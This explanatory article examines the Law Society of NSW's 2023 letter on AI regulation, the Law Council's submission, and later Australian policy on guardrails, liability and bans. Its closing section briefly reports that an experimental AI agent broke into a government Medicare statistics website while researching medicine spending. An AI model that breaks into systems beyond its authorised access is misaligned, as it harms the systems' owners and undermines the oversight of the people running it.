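# The Law Society of NSW's 2023 submission on safe and responsible AI

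## The letter and the consultation it answered

The Law Society of New South Wales (the Law Society) represents the solicitors of Australia's most populous state and helps to regulate them. On 17 July 2023 it sent a seven-page letter on regulating artificial intelligence (AI) to the Law Council of Australia (the Law Council), the national body to which state law societies and bar associations belong. The Law Council was preparing a submission to the Commonwealth Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the department), which had published a discussion paper and asked the public how Australia should govern AI. The letter, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), has the same title as the discussion paper.

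### What the department asked

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released its discussion paper on 1 June 2023. Ed Husic, the Minister for Industry and Science, presented it together with a scientific report on generative AI from the National Science and Technology Council in a media release titled *Safe and responsible AI*. Husic said Australia already had some safeguards and the Government wanted to know whether they were fit for purpose. Those safeguards consisted of general law, such as consumer and privacy law, and voluntary ethics principles dating from 2019. The department (2023) invited views on further voluntary measures, enforceable ones such as laws and mandatory standards, or both.

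The consultation's stated aim was to find gaps in domestic governance and possible ways to fill them. "Governance" included business practices and technical standards as well as regulation. According to the paper's description on APO, an online library of policy documents, the department excluded the labour market, national security, intellectual property and purely military uses of AI.

The consultation included automated decision-making, which means using a computer system to make all or a substantial part of a decision about a person. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, a separate consultation on government services, defines it in much the same way. Automated decision-making is older than AI and need not involve it. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* gives examples ranging from a system that calculates a payment using a formula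 in legislation to machine-learning tools that make predictions. A person whose benefit falls because a formula was programmed wrongly has therefore been subject to automated decision-making, even if most people would hesitate to call the program AI.

The law firm Cornwalls reprinted the department's 20 questions in *Mind the Gap* (2023). One was about definitions, three were about gaps and coordination within government, and one was about foreign measures that might suit Australia. Six more were about "target areas", including whether government and business should face different rules, where transparency matters most, and whether Australia should ban any high-risk application outright. Another two were about the effect of bans on trade and the arrangements for checking that products meet standards.

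The remaining seven were about a risk-based approach, in which legal requirements increase with the harm that a use of AI could do. The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) gives examples from both ends of the scale. The discussion paper had listed surgical robots as high-risk, while some respondents named parcel screening as a use that needed no extra rules. Under a risk-based law, the robot's maker would have to meet substantial requirements before selling it, while the parcel company might have no new obligations.

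The Department of Industry, Science and Resources extended the deadline for submissions from 26 July 2023 to 4 August. It received 510 submissions and published 448, according to its *Published responses* page, although the page's counter shows 447. The rest were submitted privately. About a fifth of all submissions came from individuals. The department also heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and more than 200 at roundtables.

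In its January 2024 report on the consultation, the Government found a consensus among submissions that a risk-based approach was appropriate, but disagreement about how to carry it out. The Law Society also supported a risk-based approach. Its views on the details are more distinctive, especially on when a ban is justified.

### From a state committee to a federal department

The Law Council of Australia dates from 1933 and represents the legal profession on federal matters. Its 17 members are 16 state and territory law societies and bar associations, and Law Firms Australia. A board of 23 directors sets its policy, with one seat for each member organisation and six for elected executive members, according to the Law Council's *Inquiry into the opportunities and impacts of the uptake of artificial intelligence* (2024). In 2023 the Law Council represented more than 90,000 lawyers. The Law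 Society of NSW is a member, as is the New South Wales Bar Association, which represents the state's barristers.

A state body with a view on a federal proposal can send it to the Law Council, which files a single submission drawing on contributions from its members and its own specialist committees. For the AI consultation, the Law Society's Privacy and Data Law Committee contributed to a letter that the Law Society's president, Cassandra Banks, signed and sent to James Popple, the Law Council's chief executive. The letter is dated 17 July, nine days before the original deadline. The Law Council's submission to the department is dated 17 August, 13 days after the extended deadline, presumably by arrangement.

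In that submission the Law Council thanked the Law Society and its counterparts in Queensland, South Australia and Victoria, along with its own Futures Committee and five committees of its Business Law Section. It reused several paragraphs of the Law Society's letter almost word for word, including the call for a framework that is "flexible, scalable, and future-proof" and the three sub-headings under which the Law Society had explained those terms.

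The Law Council made small changes to these paragraphs, some of which affect their meaning. The Law Society wanted Australian organisations to be able to adopt and produce AI, and the Law Council added that they should be able to detect its misappropriation. It asked for "substantive accountability" along the supply chain where the Law Society had asked for accountability. It also added a sentence on protecting existing rights, such as intellectual property and confidential information. Although it borrowed wording here, the Law Council took a more precautionary line than the Law Society elsewhere in its submission.

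The letter was a submission to the Law Council, although people often describe it as a submission to the department. The mistake is easy to make because the letter has the discussion paper's title and the Law Society later cited it in a footnote simply as a "Submission". The letter opens by thanking the Law Council for the chance to contribute to the Council's own submission. The Law Society's magazine, LSJ (2023), and the Law Society of New South Wales' *Opportunities and impacts arising out of the uptake of artificial intelligence* (2024) also report a submission to the Law Council. None of these three documents mentions a separate filing with the department, but that does not rule one out, and 62 of the 510 submissions never became public.

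The Law Society followed the same procedure twice more in 2024. In May it wrote to the Law Council about a Senate inquiry into AI. The Law Council made its submission 12 days later and attached its 2023 submission as an appendix, so the Law Society's sentences on flexibility and scale reached a parliamentary committee as well as the department. In September the Law Society wrote again, in *Mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), about the ten legal duties that the Government was then proposing for high-risk AI. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024) lists the Law Society among three state bodies whose contributions informed its reply.

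### What the letter contains

Early in the letter, the Law Society supports principles-based legislation, which sets general duties and leaves the details of applying them to regulators, guidance and the regulated bodies. For example, if a bank uses software to decide who gets a loan, a prescriptive statute might require it to test the software every six months against a fixed list of measures. A principles-based statute would require the bank to treat applicants fairly and be able to explain its decisions, and the regulator would publish guidance on what that requires of lending software.

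The Law Society wanted both principles-based legislation and a risk-based approach. The two are compatible, because Parliament can write a duty in general terms and still make it stricter for dangerous uses than for harmless ones. However, the Law Society was somewhat ambiguous about risk. Sometimes it meant the European Union's scheme, in which the law sorts uses of AI by their danger. At other times it meant companies' existing risk management, which they could widen to cover "algorithm risk". Supporting this kind of risk management does not imply supporting the EU's scheme, because a company can manage its own risks well or badly under almost any law.

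The letter has nine main headings.

| Heading in the letter | The Law Society's main point |
|---|---|
| General comments | Australia needs a framework that works alongside other countries' rules, builds on existing laws and business processes, and makes every entity in the AI supply chain legally responsible. |
| Australia's place in the global economy | Australian organisations mostly use AI that others supply, so the country should stay reasonably close to the rules of its main partners while helping its own developers to grow. |
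| The fundamental policy question | Australia should look first to its existing regulatory frameworks, drawing on British and European ideas and on product stewardship, under which each party from first developer to final supplier answers for the AI. |
| Private sector and public sector uses of AI | An organisation may need an "AI gatekeeper" who is responsible for how and when it deploys AI, and government should meet a higher standard than business. |
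| Monitoring and review | Five years is too long to wait before reviewing an AI law, and quick detection of harm, backed by compensation and penalties, can often make a ban unnecessary. |
| Human rights and AI | Because Australia has no federal bill of rights, it may do better to frame regulation by the harms to be reduced, an approach known as harm minimisation. |
| Automated decision making (ADM) | People should know when and how a system decides about them, receive a report in which they can find errors, and keep their access to independent review. |
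| Infrastructure and AI | Existing law on critical infrastructure does not deal sufficiently with AI. |
| Privacy | AI risk assessments should take account of those that organisations already make under the Privacy Act 1988. |

These headings do not follow the department's questions, and the letter leaves some of the questions unanswered. The first question was about the definition of AI, and the Law Society did not offer one. When the department asked about bans, it mentioned social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and facial recognition, but neither appears in the letter. The letter also does not discuss general-purpose models as a class, though the Law Society noted that anyone can get generative AI tools and that staff were quite possibly using them without permission.

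The Law Society returned to the definition of AI in its May 2024 letter. It wrote that "AI" covers a broad range of computer science going back to about the 1950s. It suggested that Australia agree on which characteristics of the technology need regulating, instead of aiming the law at one system or version.

The letter contains no numbered recommendations. The Law Society's proposals are spread through the text and vary a good deal in strength. Some are firm. The Law Society "generally" supports principles-based legislation, and it does not support a standalone framework that neglects existing ones. Many others are softer. Six times the Law Society finds "merit" in something, which is much weaker than asking Parliament to enact it. Examples include the European Union's risk-based model, the state government's framework for checking its own AI projects, and a system of monitoring and detection.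 The letter may be tentative partly because the Law Council would be writing the actual submission.

The letter covers liability, meaning who must pay when AI causes harm, in one brief passage. The Law Society wrote that the choice of remedies needed careful thought, and that Australia's approach to liability should take account of its existing product laws and of foreign developments. Its only foreign example was the European Union's AI Liability Directive, then still a proposal. The Law Society did not say whether a developer or the business using its product should bear the loss, or what an injured person should have to prove. It wrote more about responsibility in general, but a duty to manage risk does not by itself give anyone a right to damages.

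The letter also does not discuss solicitors' use of AI, the courts or legal aid. The omission is understandable, since none of the department's 20 questions concerned the legal profession and the committee behind the letter specialised in privacy and data. The Law Council's submission, however, had a heading on the justice system and the legal sector. The Law Society gave its views on legal practice in later documents, chiefly its guidance to solicitors.

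## The kind of AI law the letter asked for

The Law Society wanted its principles-based legislation to build on existing laws, regulators and company procedures. It explained "flexible", "scalable" and "future-proof" in more specific terms than the words suggest.

The Law Society used "flexible" to mean that the framework should build on what organisations already do, such as enterprise risk management, software project reviews and privacy assessments. It should also take account of existing law on privacy, data security, product safety, consumer protection and discrimination. "Scalable" meant that Australian regulation should allow for data and cloud services moving between countries, because several sets of foreign rules may have shaped an AI product before an Australian organisation buys it. A "future-proof" framework would let Australian organisations produce AI as well as adopt it.

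### Existing law with general duties added

Suppose a large Australian retailer buys American software to rank job applicants. The Privacy Act 1988 governs how the retailer handles the applicants' details. If the software ranks older applicants lower, age discrimination law applies much as it would if a manager had done the ranking. If the American company made false claims about its product, the retailer may have a remedy under the Australian Consumer Law, whose ban on misleading conduct also covers dealings between businesses.

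Courts have already applied general law of this kind to algorithms. In 2020 the Federal Court found that the hotel-booking site Trivago had misled customers by saying it would help them find the cheapest rates. Its algorithm gave significant weight to how much booking sites paid Trivago for each click. Customers overpaid by $38 million and Trivago had to pay $44.7 million in penalties, according to *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, the submission from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (Davis, Farthing and Santow, 2023).

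Under existing law, a rejected applicant can complain of age discrimination, but the same law does not expressly require the American developer to check its software for bias before selling it. The principles-based legislation the Law Society proposed would make every entity in the supply chain legally responsible and give each one incentives to assess possible harms, reduce them and manage any remaining risk. The Law Society thought existing risk frameworks could largely handle this, because AI amplified familiar risks more than it created new ones. It did not draft the duties, so it is hard to say how much they would add to what the retailer must already do.

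The Law Society also wanted Parliament to review any AI law more often than usual. Australian statutes commonly provide for a review after five years. It considered this too long when nobody yet knew all the tasks AI would perform, but it did not propose a different interval. It pointed to recent data breaches, which had happened despite a mature Privacy Act and established cybersecurity requirements. This is not a very good example, because more frequent reviews might not have stopped the criminals. Later events support the argument better, since a statute passed in mid-2023 with a five-year review would not be reviewed until 2028, and by July 2026 the Government had already changed its approach to AI regulation twice.

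### Aligning with larger markets

The economic argument starts from Australia's position as a buyer of AI. The Law Society saw value in keeping Australia's rules close to those of the United Kingdom, the European Union, the United States, Canada and Singapore, as long as this was reasonably practicable and consistent with protecting Australians.

If Australia required something quite different, foreign suppliers might not bother to comply. Davis and colleagues observed that multinational companies save money by using one set of compliance measures everywhere, and that some avoid markets with special requirements. The Law Council of Australia added that heavy regulation can favour companies that are already dominant, because regulation usually imposes some fixed costs, which a large company can recover over more sales than a small one. It argued that this effect is greater if Australia's rules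 differ greatly from those elsewhere.

The Law Society did not want legal alignment with other countries to make Australia permanently dependent on foreign AI. It expected long-term economic damage if the country remained a net user of AI, and thought international standards could help. The International Organization for Standardization was developing an AI framework with more than 50 countries. If Australia followed it, Australian retailers could more easily buy foreign software, and Australian developers could more easily sell abroad. The Law Society also wanted Australia to help write international rules, because it would have less influence over them if it only watched.

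Common standards would remove one obstacle for Australian developers, but capital, computing power and skilled staff probably matter more, and the letter contains no proposals on these. Aligning with five jurisdictions is also difficult because their regulatory models differ. The Law Society dealt with this by comparing two of them.

### The British and European models

The British government published its model in a white paper in March 2023. It set out five principles, which the Law Society later listed:

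- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Existing regulators would apply the principles in their own fields, with some central coordination. For example, the retailer's ranking software and a hospital's diagnostic tool would both have to be fair, but different regulators would decide what fairness required of each.

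The Law Society thought this might suit Australia in the short term. Regulators could adapt the principles to the industries they knew. Britain also has a common law system like Australia's, in which judges develop much of the law through their decisions.

The Law Society was less sure about the European Union's proposed AI Act. It liked the idea of basing rules on risk, since companies already manage risk, but was concerned that the European approach might not be flexible enough for such a fast-moving technology. The letter does not explain this concern further, but one likely reason is that the European law depends on lists of banned and high-risk uses, and a new use may not fit any of them. The law's history gives the concern some support. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, and legislators had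 to add them later. However, the final Act is more flexible than its lists may suggest, because the Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses without a new statute.

The Law Society wanted principles in legislation, but the British government, whose model it preferred, did not design its principles to be statutory, as the Law Society noted in May 2024. In the retailer example, a British-style regulator could act on unfair ranking only if the retailer had also broken an existing law. If Parliament had put the principle of fairness into a statute, breaching that principle could be enough.

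The Law Society, then, mainly took from Britain the use of existing regulators. In its September 2024 letter, it gave a better model for the legal form, the Australian Privacy Principles. The Privacy Act gives these principles legal force, while guidance interprets them and keeps them flexible. The comparison shows that Australia can legislate in this way, but it is less useful for showing how several regulators would apply the same principles consistently, since the privacy principles have one main federal regulator.

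Both foreign models have developed since 2023. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its bans began to apply in February 2025. Most of its rules for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the supporting technical standards were not ready. In Britain, the government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. By that September the Law Society was referring to a British plan for a standalone AI Act, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The approach that the Law Society had recommended for the short term had therefore lasted longer than Britain's plans suggested.

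### Harm minimisation without a bill of rights

The Law Society's other reason for not simply copying European law was that Australia has no federal bill of rights. European courts interpret the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, in light of human rights, and the Law Society argued that this gives it a wider and more protective effect than Australian privacy law. Australian courts might therefore read a provision copied word for word from European law more narrowly than European courts do.

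The Law Society suggested basing Australian AI law on harm minimisation, having concluded that the law should not depend mainly on human rights to make AI trustworthy. It cited Canada, which based its approach on human rights but described its aims as reducing risk and harm. Effects on human rights would still be a key consideration in designing the Australian framework.

Harm minimisation is a sensible response to the absence of a bill of rights, but someone still has to decide what counts as a harm. An older applicant whom the retailer's software wrongly rejects has lost the chance of a job. It is less clear whether an applicant is harmed if the software infers her personality from her writing and then ranks her correctly. A right to privacy would give a court a starting point, whereas harm minimisation gives it little guidance until Parliament or a regulator specifies the harms.

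As a partial answer, Davis and colleagues proposed that the law define risk by the likely effect on rights it already protects, including human, consumer, employment and property rights. They contrasted unwanted soft drink advertising with racial discrimination against someone applying for a home loan, which is far more severe because it violates a human right. Australia could assess risk this way without a federal bill of rights, but people would be protected only as far as existing statutes protect them.

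The Law Council said harm minimisation might be appropriate until Australia adopted a federal human rights charter, which it recommended. The Law Society's letter had not recommended a charter. The Law Council also stressed that Australia is a party to seven key human rights treaties and must comply with them whether or not it has a charter.

### The Law Council and the Human Technology Institute

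The Law Council's submission reused much of the Law Society's framework but was more supportive of regulation, favouring a "strengthened and precautionary approach". The Law Council thought experience with social media and privacy justified caution about a technology whose limits nobody knew. It also said that people affected by AI had much less information than the companies using it and often lacked the resources to challenge them. It considered voluntary measures unlikely to be enough where AI could do significant harm and companies had little incentive to prevent it.

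The Law Council took a qualified precautionary approach. It wanted additional regulation where there was evidence that existing law was insufficient, whereas precaution often means acting before that evidence is available. It asked for a taskforce to study Australian and foreign law for 18 months and then recommend reforms, with earlier action on problems that were already clear.

The Law Council opposed a comprehensive AI Act. It expected such an Act to need significant revision soon, because the technology and public attitudes would change and companies were building AI into so many products. It preferred expanding existing laws, adding targeted ones where necessary, prohibiting some uses and setting mandatory standards.

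The Law Council also disagreed with the Law Society about whether government should meet a higher standard than business. The Law Society thought it should, partly because government agencies often have to give reasons for their decisions. The Law Council agreed that government should set an example, but it opposed a broad distinction between the sectors. Private companies can also seriously affect people's rights, and they sometimes carry out government functions. If a company assesses benefit claims for an agency, it may be unclear which standard applies.

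The two bodies' apparent disagreement about a "bespoke" Australian model is mostly a matter of wording. The Law Society had warned that a bespoke approach could damage the economy if it ignored international negotiations. The Law Council repeated this warning almost word for word, but elsewhere in the same submission it called for "an optimal and bespoke approach for Australia", meaning that Australia should study foreign models and then adapt them to its own constitution, laws and market. In May 2024 the Law Society quoted the Law Council's sentence and agreed that Australia should adapt any framework to its own conditions. It also said a single AI statute like the EU's would not be appropriate for Australia.

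The Human Technology Institute's submission, dated 9 August 2023, recommended an Australian AI Act. Davis and colleagues argued that government and industry had relied too much on voluntary ethics principles, which had done little to change behaviour. They cited a survey in which only 35% of Australians thought current safeguards were adequate.

The Law Society's proposed Act would define key terms, amend other laws and establish an independent AI Commissioner to advise government, regulators and business. It would also let the minister make rules, which could include a framework for checking AI in the private sector. Ministers can usually change such rules faster than Parliament can change a statute. Like the Law Council, the Law Society did not want one law containing every obligation about AI, and thought most law should apply regardless of the technology involved. It also advised against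 copying the text or structure of the EU's AI law.

For the retailer, the practical difference might be fairly small at first. Discrimination and privacy law would still apply to its software under either proposal, but the institute's would also give the minister a ready way to require the retailer to assess the software before using it. The institute also wanted Australians to have protection equivalent to that of people in the EU, a more demanding goal than the Law Society's "degree of alignment".

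### From guardrails to national standards

In its interim response of 17 January 2024, the Government said it would focus on high-risk settings, where harm could be difficult to reverse, and leave most low-risk uses largely alone. It committed to considering mandatory guardrails, meaning legal duties on those who develop or use AI in high-risk settings. In February it appointed a temporary expert group to advise on them.

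The department proposed ten guardrails in September 2024, in its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. Nine were identical to those in a voluntary standard for all organisations using AI. The Law Society commented on each of the ten.

| Proposed guardrail | Law Society's comment |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish a process for accountability | The process should follow best practice. |
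| 2. Identify and reduce risks | Organisations need specific examples, especially if they only use the final product. |
| 3. Protect AI systems and manage data | Guidance should set benchmarks for data quality, origin and security. |
| 4. Test AI and monitor it in use | Accredited people should do the testing, and someone accountable in the organisation should receive the results. |
| 5. Enable human control | Supported. |
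| 6. Tell people about AI decisions, interactions and content | Supported, but the Government should explain how this fits with planned privacy disclosures. |
| 7. Let affected people challenge the use of AI or its results | Organisations should deal with challenges promptly and communicate clearly. |
| 8. Share information along the supply chain | Supported, because transparency makes regulation more robust. |
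| 9. Keep records so that others can assess compliance | Records should meet external standards, such as those in archives legislation. |
| 10. Assess and certify compliance | Accredited third parties, government bodies or regulators should do this, and not the organisations themselves. |

The Law Society was now asking for more detail than in 2023. It supported defining "high-risk" through principles, which it said was consistent with its earlier view, but it also wanted a non-exhaustive list of examples under each principle. The examples would give a developer designing a new tool a better idea of whether the duties applied. The Law Society had also come to see merit in banning some practices.

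The department offered three ways of turning the guardrails into law. Under option 1, Parliament would add them to existing laws, one area at a time. The Law Society thought this would reduce inconsistency and duplication but take longer. Option 2 was a new framework law, with changes to existing laws so that current regulators could enforce the guardrails. The Law Society called this a middle ground, but said it would probably not cover AI developers and other areas outside existing laws. In the retailer's case, the new duties might apply to the retailer but not to the American developer.

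Option 3 was a new AI Act for the whole economy. The Law Society thought this could bring Australia's laws closer to those of other countries, although it would probably overlap with existing legislation and need frequent amendment. It did not choose between the options, but it was more open to a standalone Act than it had been four months earlier. Its reasons were that the EU had a new AI Act, Britain planned its own, and the guardrails would cover only high-risk uses.

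The guardrails resembled the principles-based legislation that the Law Society had proposed in 2023, since they were general duties with legal force, but this does not show that the letter influenced them. The Law Society's wording clearly appeared in the Law Council's submission, but that was one of 510 submissions, and many others also supported a risk-based approach. The guardrails were also more like other sources, since the voluntary standard broadly matched an international standard on managing AI and a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

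The Government did not proceed with the guardrails. By 2025 it favoured a light-touch approach aimed at productivity, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. In the National AI Plan of December 2025, it based its policy on existing law. The plan's chapter on safety, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, leaves existing regulators responsible for AI in their own fields and does not mention the guardrails. A new AI Safety Institute would test AI, share information and advise regulators. The Government would add targeted laws where needed and offer businesses voluntary guidance.

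This was close to the British model and to what the Law Society had said about using existing regulators, but it lacked the new statutory duties that the Law Society had wanted to place on the whole supply chain. Again, it is hard to establish whether the letter influenced the policy, because Australia already relied on general law and voluntary principles before the 2023 consultation. The Government could have arrived at the policy by keeping what it had. If it had adopted the letter's more distinctive ideas, that would be better evidence of influence, but the chapter contains neither a general duty of product stewardship nor a fixed period for reviewing AI law.

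The Government changed direction again on 15 July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and two ministers responsible for industry and technology, Ayres and Charlton, announced that the Government would legislate a set of Australian Standards for AI, probably in early 2027. A new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department would design the standards. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) described the announcement as a shift from the National AI Plan's preference for voluntary guidance and targeted amendments.

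Unlike the framework in the 2023 letter, the standards are mainly about large data centres, the training of AI models and copyright. Operators of large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid, cut their power use when the grid needed it and use water efficiently. AI companies should not be able to train on Australian creative works without the artist's control. None of this would govern how the retailer treats its job applicants, but the ministers promised to set out priorities for consumer safety separately.

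Albanese and colleagues also said that Australia would be the first country to legislate such standards. This is almost the opposite of the Law Society's advice to stay close to larger markets, although that advice was about using AI services, not building data centres. The Office of AI does share the Law Society's wish for Australia to be more than a user of AI, and one of its tasks is to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. But if foreign companies do most of the training, Australia could host a good deal of AI development without owning much of it.

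Neely (2026) reported in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that a September consultation paper gave more detail, proposing rules for data centres of 30 megawatts or more and safety conditions for training frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The Government also released draft bills on privacy and a digital duty of care, and in November it announced further safety duties for frontier developers and a regulator to enforce them. Neely described the result as a series of obligations, each with its own timetable. This is quite different from the single coherent framework the Law Society wanted, though it avoids the comprehensive AI Act the Law Council opposed.

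## Bans, liability and responsibility along the supply chain

The Law Society of New South Wales answered the department's question about bans with a general test, not a list of uses. It thought the law need not restrict or prohibit a use in advance if four conditions held:

- Someone is likely to detect a significant harm to people or the environment promptly.
- Money is an appropriate remedy for the people who suffered the harm.
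- Penalties are "appropriately substantial".
- Claimants and regulators are likely enough to recover damages or penalties that companies have an incentive to reduce the risk properly.

The Law Society called this approach "detect and respond" and compared it to cybersecurity. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity agency, groups the security principles in its manual under the headings govern, protect, detect and respond. The comparison is a good argument for monitoring AI in use, but a weaker one against advance controls, because the manual expects organisations to protect their systems as well as monitor them.

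The Law Society expected each company to assess and reduce its own risks before any harm occurred, because it would otherwise have to pay for that harm and not because a statute listed the precautions. It argued that advance prohibitions were very difficult to draft well when people were using AI for such varied and unpredictable tasks. It also asked whether laws forcing companies to use a particular method of risk assessment were justified, or whether the incentives were enough. The main exception was infrastructure, where it wanted "particularly wide-reaching safeguards".

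### How the conditions depend on each other

Suppose a lender's faulty software will cost its customers A$10 million unless the lender spends A$6 million on fixing it. (The example is an illustration and does not come from the letter.) The repair is worth making, because it costs less than the harm. But suppose also that anyone detects the harm only half the time, and that the lender ends up paying in 80% of the detected cases. Its expected liability is then:

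0.5 × 0.8 × A$10 million = A$4 million

A lender that cares only about money will leave the fault alone, since this saves it A$2 million on average.

Penalties can correct this. The lender pays in 40% of cases, so the repair saves it money once the total payment in each of those cases exceeds A$15 million. At A$25 million, which might be A$10 million in compensation and A$15 million in penalties, its expected liability equals the full harm. The lender then has a financial reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

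Higher penalties can therefore make up for poor detection, but only to a point. If the chance of detecting the harm were one in ten, the lender would have to pay A$125 million. A court might find that disproportionate to a loss of A$10 million, and the lender might not have the money.

The condition about money as a remedy mainly protects the people harmed, since a large enough penalty could make the lender careful even if compensation did nothing for its customers. A borrower who paid too much interest can get it back, but a patient who dies because a diagnostic tool missed a tumour cannot be compensated in that way, even if the penalty makes other hospitals more careful. Finding faults quickly matters for a similar reason. If the software overcharges customers by A$1 million a month, finding the fault after two months instead of ten spares them A$8 million.

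In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which the Law Society did not cite, the economist Steven Shavell compared making companies pay after an accident with regulating their safety beforehand. Liability has the advantage where companies know more than regulators about their risks and the cost of reducing them. It also tends to be cheaper to administer, because courts get involved only after harm occurs. Regulation has the advantage where a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or might escape a lawsuit because victims cannot trace the harm to it. Shavell concluded that the best policy would usually combine the two.

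The Law Society's point about drafting bans resembles Shavell's argument about knowledge: a legislator is unlikely to foresee what a developer will build. Its conditions on detection and recovery address harm that nobody traces. It said less about companies that cannot pay, although the likelihood of recovery presumably covers them. If the lender in the example had only A$5 million, its expected liability could never exceed A$2 million, even if the penalty rose from A$25 million to A$250 million. Compulsory insurance might help, but the Law Society did not propose it in its letter.

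The letter also has no figures for how likely detection must be or how large a penalty must be to count as substantial. Two people could apply the test to the same product and disagree, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a rule for deciding cases.

### Product stewardship and disclosure

When a harm is detected, someone also needs to be able to tell which company caused it. Suppose an American developer sells its applicant-ranking software to an Australian supplier, which adapts it for the retailer. An older applicant misses out on a job because the ranking is biased. The bias might come from the developer's training data, the supplier's changes or the retailer's settings, and the applicant cannot see any of them.

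The Law Society proposed product stewardship for such chains. Each party would be responsible for the AI and would also have to meet transparency and disclosure standards at its own stage. In the example, the developer would tell the supplier how it had trained and tested the software. The supplier would pass this on to the retailer and explain the changes it had made, so that the retailer had enough information to understand how the product worked.

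Besides disclosure between companies, the Law Society wanted regulators to be able to verify that a company had appropriate risk management and that it worked as intended. It suggested requiring companies to disclose that they had carried out an AI risk assessment, though not necessarily what was in it. This would protect confidential information, but regulators would need to see more than the public does, because they cannot judge an assessment's quality if they know only that it exists.

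The Law Society observed that consumers cannot see incorrect decisions that others make about them using AI. It thought that only telling them a company used AI would probably give them too little redress, and compared such messages to privacy notices, which have similar limits. The applicant might learn from a notice on the retailer's website that software had ranked her, but not that the ranking was wrong, who was responsible or how to get another decision.

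Making everyone accountable does not settle how much each should pay. Suppose penalties raise expected liability in the lender example to A$10 million, but the law divides this equally among a developer, a supplier and the lender, so each expects to pay about A$3.3 million. If only the developer can fix the fault, and the repair costs A$6 million, it has no reason to do so unless the other two contribute. They might agree to this by contract, but a small Australian customer has little bargaining power over a large foreign developer.

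Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation, addressed this problem in its submission to a later Treasury review, which it describes in *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*. It argued that developers should bear the risks of harm from their systems, because the Australian businesses deploying them often lack the means to manage those risks. It also said that regulation must identify risky behaviour in most cases and impose consequences large enough to discourage it. The Law Society's reasoning about detection and penalties is similar, but Good Ancestors is clearer about who should face the penalties.

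### The missing rules on liability

In its brief passage on liability, the Law Society pointed to existing product law and the proposed AI Liability Directive without discussing either.

The Australian Consumer Law already allows a person injured by a product with a safety defect to claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. Its definition of goods includes computer software. If a foreign manufacturer has no place of business in Australia, the importer generally counts as the manufacturer, so the injured person has someone local to sue. It is less clear how well these rules fit AI that customers use as an online service, or a model that changes after its sale.

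The European directive would have dealt mainly with evidence. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 because people harmed by AI may be unable to find out what went wrong inside it. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The defendant could have tried to rebut that presumption. These rules could have mattered more to the rejected job applicant than the size of any penalty, because they would have raised her chance of winning.

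The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The EU did adopt a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, which expressly covers software, including AI, and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. This may now be the more useful comparison for Australia, because it extends product law instead of creating a separate regime for AI.

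Australia's own review began in October 2024, when the Treasury consulted on how the Australian Consumer Law applied to AI. The questions, listed by Good Ancestors, included how to distribute liability between manufacturers and suppliers. In its final report in 2025, the Treasury found the existing law broadly able to deal with AI and preferred to clarify it rather than replace it. Capital Brief reported that in July 2026, three years after the letter, the Government asked the minister Andrew Leigh to lead an examination of how consumer law could address AI risks.

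### The Law Society's later view on bans

In its 2024 proposals for mandatory guardrails, the Government asked again about banning high-risk uses. This time the Law Society of New South Wales saw merit in banning practices with an unacceptable level of risk, meaning those whose risk could not be mitigated or whose consequences for individuals and communities would be unacceptable and impossible to remedy.

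The Law Society suggested making any ban through subordinate legislation (rules that a minister or agency makes under an Act) so that it could be adapted as AI developed. It said the rules should define the prohibited practice clearly and explain why its risk was unacceptable. As a possible guide, it listed the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits, including subliminal manipulation, social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. It warned that some of the terms, such as "untargeted" collection of facial images, were open to interpretation.

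This is mostly consistent with the 2023 test, which set out when a ban was unnecessary. One condition was that money should be an appropriate remedy, and irremediable harm doesn't meet it. Several of the European bans also cover harms that don't meet the other conditions. For example, an employee who misses a promotion because software misread her expression may never learn why, so the harm is unlikely to be detected promptly. The Law Society also wrote in 2023 that incentives could address "many" AI risks, which did not rule out all bans.

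The reference to risks that nobody can mitigate is new, although it follows from the same logic. Liability encourages companies to take precautions, and it cannot do this if no effective precaution exists. A company might stop selling the product, or it might decide that the profits justify paying for the harm.

Still, the Law Society's emphasis had changed. In 2023 it treated the difficulty of drafting a lasting prohibition as a reason to avoid one. By 2024 it saw that difficulty as a reason to put the prohibition in rules that were easier to amend. The European list is also based on incompatibility with fundamental rights and values, while the Law Society had earlier preferred to frame regulation around harm. It called the list potentially instructive but did not endorse every item. The change brought the Law Society closer to the Law Council, which had taken a more precautionary position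 from the start.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an AI agent from the American company OpenAI broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions. OpenAI used this experimental model for internal training and evaluation, and it did not have all the safeguards of the company's public products. The agent was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

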